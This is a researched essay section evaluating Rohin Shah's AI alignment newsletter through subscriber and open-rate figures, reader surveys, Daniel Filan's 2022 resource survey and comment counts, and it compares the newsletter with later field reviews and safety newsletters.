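Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The six researchers in the first row are the most interesting group, because Shah hoped to improve the field's standing with people like them. If the sample was typical, about 210 subscribers were researchers of this kind, but the sample had only 25 people, so the true number could easily have been from 80 to 400. Shah found it very hard to work out why anyone he didn't already know had subscribed.

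One reader tried to explain the total using surveys of effective altruists. He estimated that there were about 10,000 of them, that roughly 2,000 saw AI risk as a top priority, and that half of those might be considering a career in it. Shah found this roughly plausible, but from his own experience he would have guessed that 100 or 200 people were trying to enter the field.

Shah was surprised that outsiders found the newsletter valuable, since he left much of the field's jargon unexplained. He thought the most likely explanation was that he had overestimated how hard it was to follow. It was also possible that people used it only to find papers, that it gave them an illusion of understanding, or that they enjoyed feeling part of an elite. A second-year college student laughed at the last idea and admitted that it might be true of them "at this point", but added that looking up unfamiliar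 things in the summaries was already building useful knowledge.

The open rate (the share of subscribers who open an email) and the click-through rate (the share who follow a link in it) are better evidence of interest than the number of subscribers, because subscribing is free.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
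| Click-through rate | 10–15% | 4% |
| Clicks per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |

The number of people opening an issue roughly doubled in two years, while the number clicking on anything hardly changed. Shah was not worried, because he expected some subscribers to lose interest over time and had done nothing to attract new ones, who are probably more likely to open emails. His issues also contained fewer items to click on, and his longer summaries gave readers less reason to open the papers.

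The last explanation makes the clicks hard to interpret. A specialist who learns a paper's main idea from Shah's summary and doesn't click through has benefited as Shah intended, but looks the same in the figures as someone who skims the email and forgets it. The open rate is also hard to interpret. Early in the pandemic it alternated between under 20% and over 40%, with nothing in between, and Shah had no idea why. Readers are unlikely to have behaved that way, so the error was probably in the counting.

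In 2021 a couple of readers asked Shah to list interesting papers he had no time to summarize. He replied that he used to do this but had stopped because nobody seemed to click on the links. If he was right, a title and a link were not enough to get readers to look at work outside their own area.

### What readers said

Some readers described almost the same benefit that Shah hoped for. One wrote in 2019 that he did not know how he would find all the relevant new papers and posts without the newsletter. Another, who called himself a relative layperson, did not gain a deep understanding of the papers but used the differences between Shah's views and those in the papers to keep a "shape of the field" in mind. A third read it only now and then and wanted a yearly account of the most important papers and trends. Shah liked the idea of a digest every 25 issues, partly because it would show him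 how stable his opinions were, but the archive contains no such digest.

Shah surveyed readers in the spring of 2021 and received 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. Respondents rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5 overall. They rated the regular summaries highest among its parts (4.27), ahead of the highlights (4.02) and the opinions (3.95), although Shah had called the opinions probably the key feature. By far the most common benefit they reported was keeping up with the field, especially with work that did not appear on the Alignment Forum.

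These ratings probably overstate how useful readers found the newsletter. The respondents amounted to about 7% of the people who opened a typical issue, and they had cared enough to fill in a form. The scale was also skewed toward praise, with "Fairly useful" as the middle option and "Keep doing this" and "This is amazing!" above it. But Shah could tell from the names that people in the field were much more likely to answer than the typical reader, so the results are some evidence about the audience he most wanted to reach.

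### Filan's survey

The best outside evidence comes from a survey by Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, an interview podcast about research on existential risk from AI. In June and July 2022, he asked people how useful they had found 24 resources on alignment, including books, courses, podcasts and talks. He had other people promote the survey so that knowing he was behind it would not affect respondents' answers about AXRP. Respondents ticked the resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated each from 0 ("not at all" useful) to 4 ("extremely"). Filan received 139 entries, but a fault in the form spoiled the ratings of anyone who went back to change an answer, leaving 99 usable entries.

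Filan reported an average rating for each resource and a "total usefulness", which is the average multiplied by the number of people who rated it. Dividing the total by the average gives the number of raters. He published only the highest scores in each group, so some of the figures below are limits rather than exact values. The groups overlap.

| Respondents | Total usefulness | Average usefulness | Number of raters |
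|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 117 (fifth) | 2.5 or less | at least 46 |
| People trying to enter the field | 76 (second) | 2.7 or less | at least 28 |
| People who spend time on alignment problems | 42 (fourth) | 2.6 (joint fifth) | 16 |
| People paid to do alignment research | 19 or less | 3.2 (second) | at most 6 |

The newsletter's best result was an average rating of 3.2 from paid researchers, second only to AI Safety Camp, a program in which participants work on research projects. However, no more than six of these researchers can have rated the newsletter. Its total usefulness score in this group was at most 19, because it was outside the top five, and 19 divided by 3.2 is 5.9. Filan gave the average a standard error of 0.4, so the newsletter's lead over resources such as AXRP, which scored 2.8, could easily be chance.

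The totals also cast doubt on Shah's 2019 statement that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter. At least 11 paid researchers in Filan's survey rated talks by alignment researchers, so at most about half of the paid researchers had spent half an hour or more on the newsletter. Eight had listened to that much of AXRP. The numbers are tiny, and by 2022 the field had newer members and the newsletter had not come out for months, but the results still don't fit a publication that almost everyone read.

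Newcomers, by contrast, used it a lot. Only the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, had a higher total among people trying to enter the field. Shah had expected this benefit to be small. But neither professionals nor newcomers put the newsletter among their top five recommendations for someone starting out. Professionals were more likely to recommend it to each other, with a score of 3.0, where 3 meant a 60–80% chance of doing so.

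Shah advertised the survey at the top of issue 172, without naming Filan. This probably brought in more respondents who knew the newsletter, which would raise the newsletter's totals. It may also have raised its averages, since people who still opened Shah's emails after five months without any probably liked them.

There is good evidence that many readers felt better informed but much weaker evidence that they were, because neither Filan nor Shah tested what readers had learned. A direct test of legibility would ask specialists what people in other subfields were working on and why, then compare the answers of subscribers and non-subscribers.

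### Shared mistakes and missing corrections

Shah worried that his errors might spread through an information cascade. Researchers might adopt a belief because it was in the newsletter, then become too confident in it because all their colleagues believed it too.

Shah thought the risk was small. The newsletter covered so much that some readers would inevitably forget any single idea, so only big ideas that he repeated often could spread this way. The clearest example was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligent system relentlessly pursues a badly specified goal, but that picture was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He would also have been very surprised if researchers had changed their whole approach just because others had, though they might give other people's opinions too much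 weight.

A reader agreed that the risk was very low, because readers could see that an opinion was Shah's and differed from the authors' view, and because people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. The reader also suggested having two contributors write separate opinions on the same paper. Shah was less reassured by the labels, since journalists' views are also recognizably their own and people still accept them uncritically. He agreed that the field's alertness helped but was not confident that it was enough.

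Shah's own example does little to settle the matter, because researchers already had views about Bostrom and Yudkowsky and so had reasons to resist his. They were more likely to defer to him about a paper in a subfield they did not follow, which is where he hoped to be most useful. The suggested safeguard also became harder to apply as the other contributors gradually stopped contributing.

Readers could have limited the damage by correcting Shah in public, but they seldom commented. In 2019 he said that, apart from one colleague, he heard from someone about the newsletter's content perhaps once every three or four weeks. His LessWrong archive shows that this continued. The median issue has one comment, and of the 173 issues, 81 have none and another 62 have between one and five.

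Shah could not tell why readers commented so little. They might have been using the newsletter as a reading list, or they might have agreed with him, since "if I was wrong on the Internet, surely someone would let me know." He wondered whether he was achieving anything if he was only telling people things they already believed. A regular commenter thought the reason was more practical, since email subscribers would never see a comment on the forum and forum readers might not care about the particular paper. The commenter suggested a separate post for each important paper. Shah thought this was worth trying but expected few other people to comment.

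The main exception is issue 80, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, which has 95 comments, nearly a fifth of the total for all issues. In it, Shah summarized four interviews with researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI, including himself. He estimated a chance of around 90% that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. Much of the thread is about whether he was too optimistic and whether "AI risk" should cover deliberate misuse and philosophical mistakes as well as technical accidents.

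One exchange concerned the accuracy of a summary. Shah had reported Paul Christiano's argument that there can't be many things that each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because together they would leave hardly any value. A reader objected that this concerns where the value lies, not what is likely to happen. For someone falling from a 90-story building, most of the expected value is in the cases where there is a net, but that does not make a net likely. Another reader asked for the summaries of Christiano's interviews to make this distinction clear, and Shah's summary now has a note directing people to a comment.

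The thread suggests that readers would argue with Shah when he took a clear position on a question they all cared about. A summary of a specialized robotics paper gave them much less to argue with, and few could have spotted a mistake in it. So the lack of comments on most newsletter issues is poor evidence that the summaries were right.

### What does the job now

The closest thing to Shah's database today is an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research. The first edition, published in 2023, said that the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, and that most existing maps of it were too old to be useful. The newsletter may have made the field easier to follow, but that effect did not last long without new issues.

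The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025. It was compiled by processing every arXiv paper on alignment and every post on the Alignment Forum, and it arranges about 800 links by research agenda, usually with a sentence or two on each agenda's aim. It includes agent foundations, which Shah mostly left out, and a "graveyard" of inactive projects, but omits policy and misuse.

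The review is better than the newsletter for seeing who is working on what, but it helps much less in judging the work. Its authors are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They link to existing criticisms of the agendas, and one of them published his editorial separately. Shah usually read a paper closely enough to explain how it worked and say which step he doubted.

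A reader also found errors in the 2025 edition, which lists his organization's work. Three of the organization's papers and posts had the right links but invented titles, and a listed criticism did not seem to exist. He suspected that text from a language model had slipped through. In reply to another question, the review's authors said they had written it entirely themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Checking with each work's authors, as Shah often did, would probably have caught mistakes like these, but doing that for 800 links would be a huge job.

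*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) picks out notable papers each month. The January 2026 issue opens with a list of findings. One is that training a model on synthetic documents about well-aligned AI cut its misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. The list serves a similar purpose to Shah's highlights, but researchers may wait up to a month for it, and it has no separate opinions.

The Center for AI Safety writes its *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) for a wider audience and tells readers they need no technical background. Issue 66 came out around the beginning of December 2025 and issue 74 on 3 June 2026, or about one issue every three weeks. Issue 74 covers a papal encyclical on AI, a mathematical conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved, and the center's own paper on how the fear of disloyal AI systems might deter reckless use of them. An outsider can learn from it what people are arguing about,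 but a specialist would find little on other subfields. The writers quote critics of the encyclical but include no outside opinion on the center's paper.
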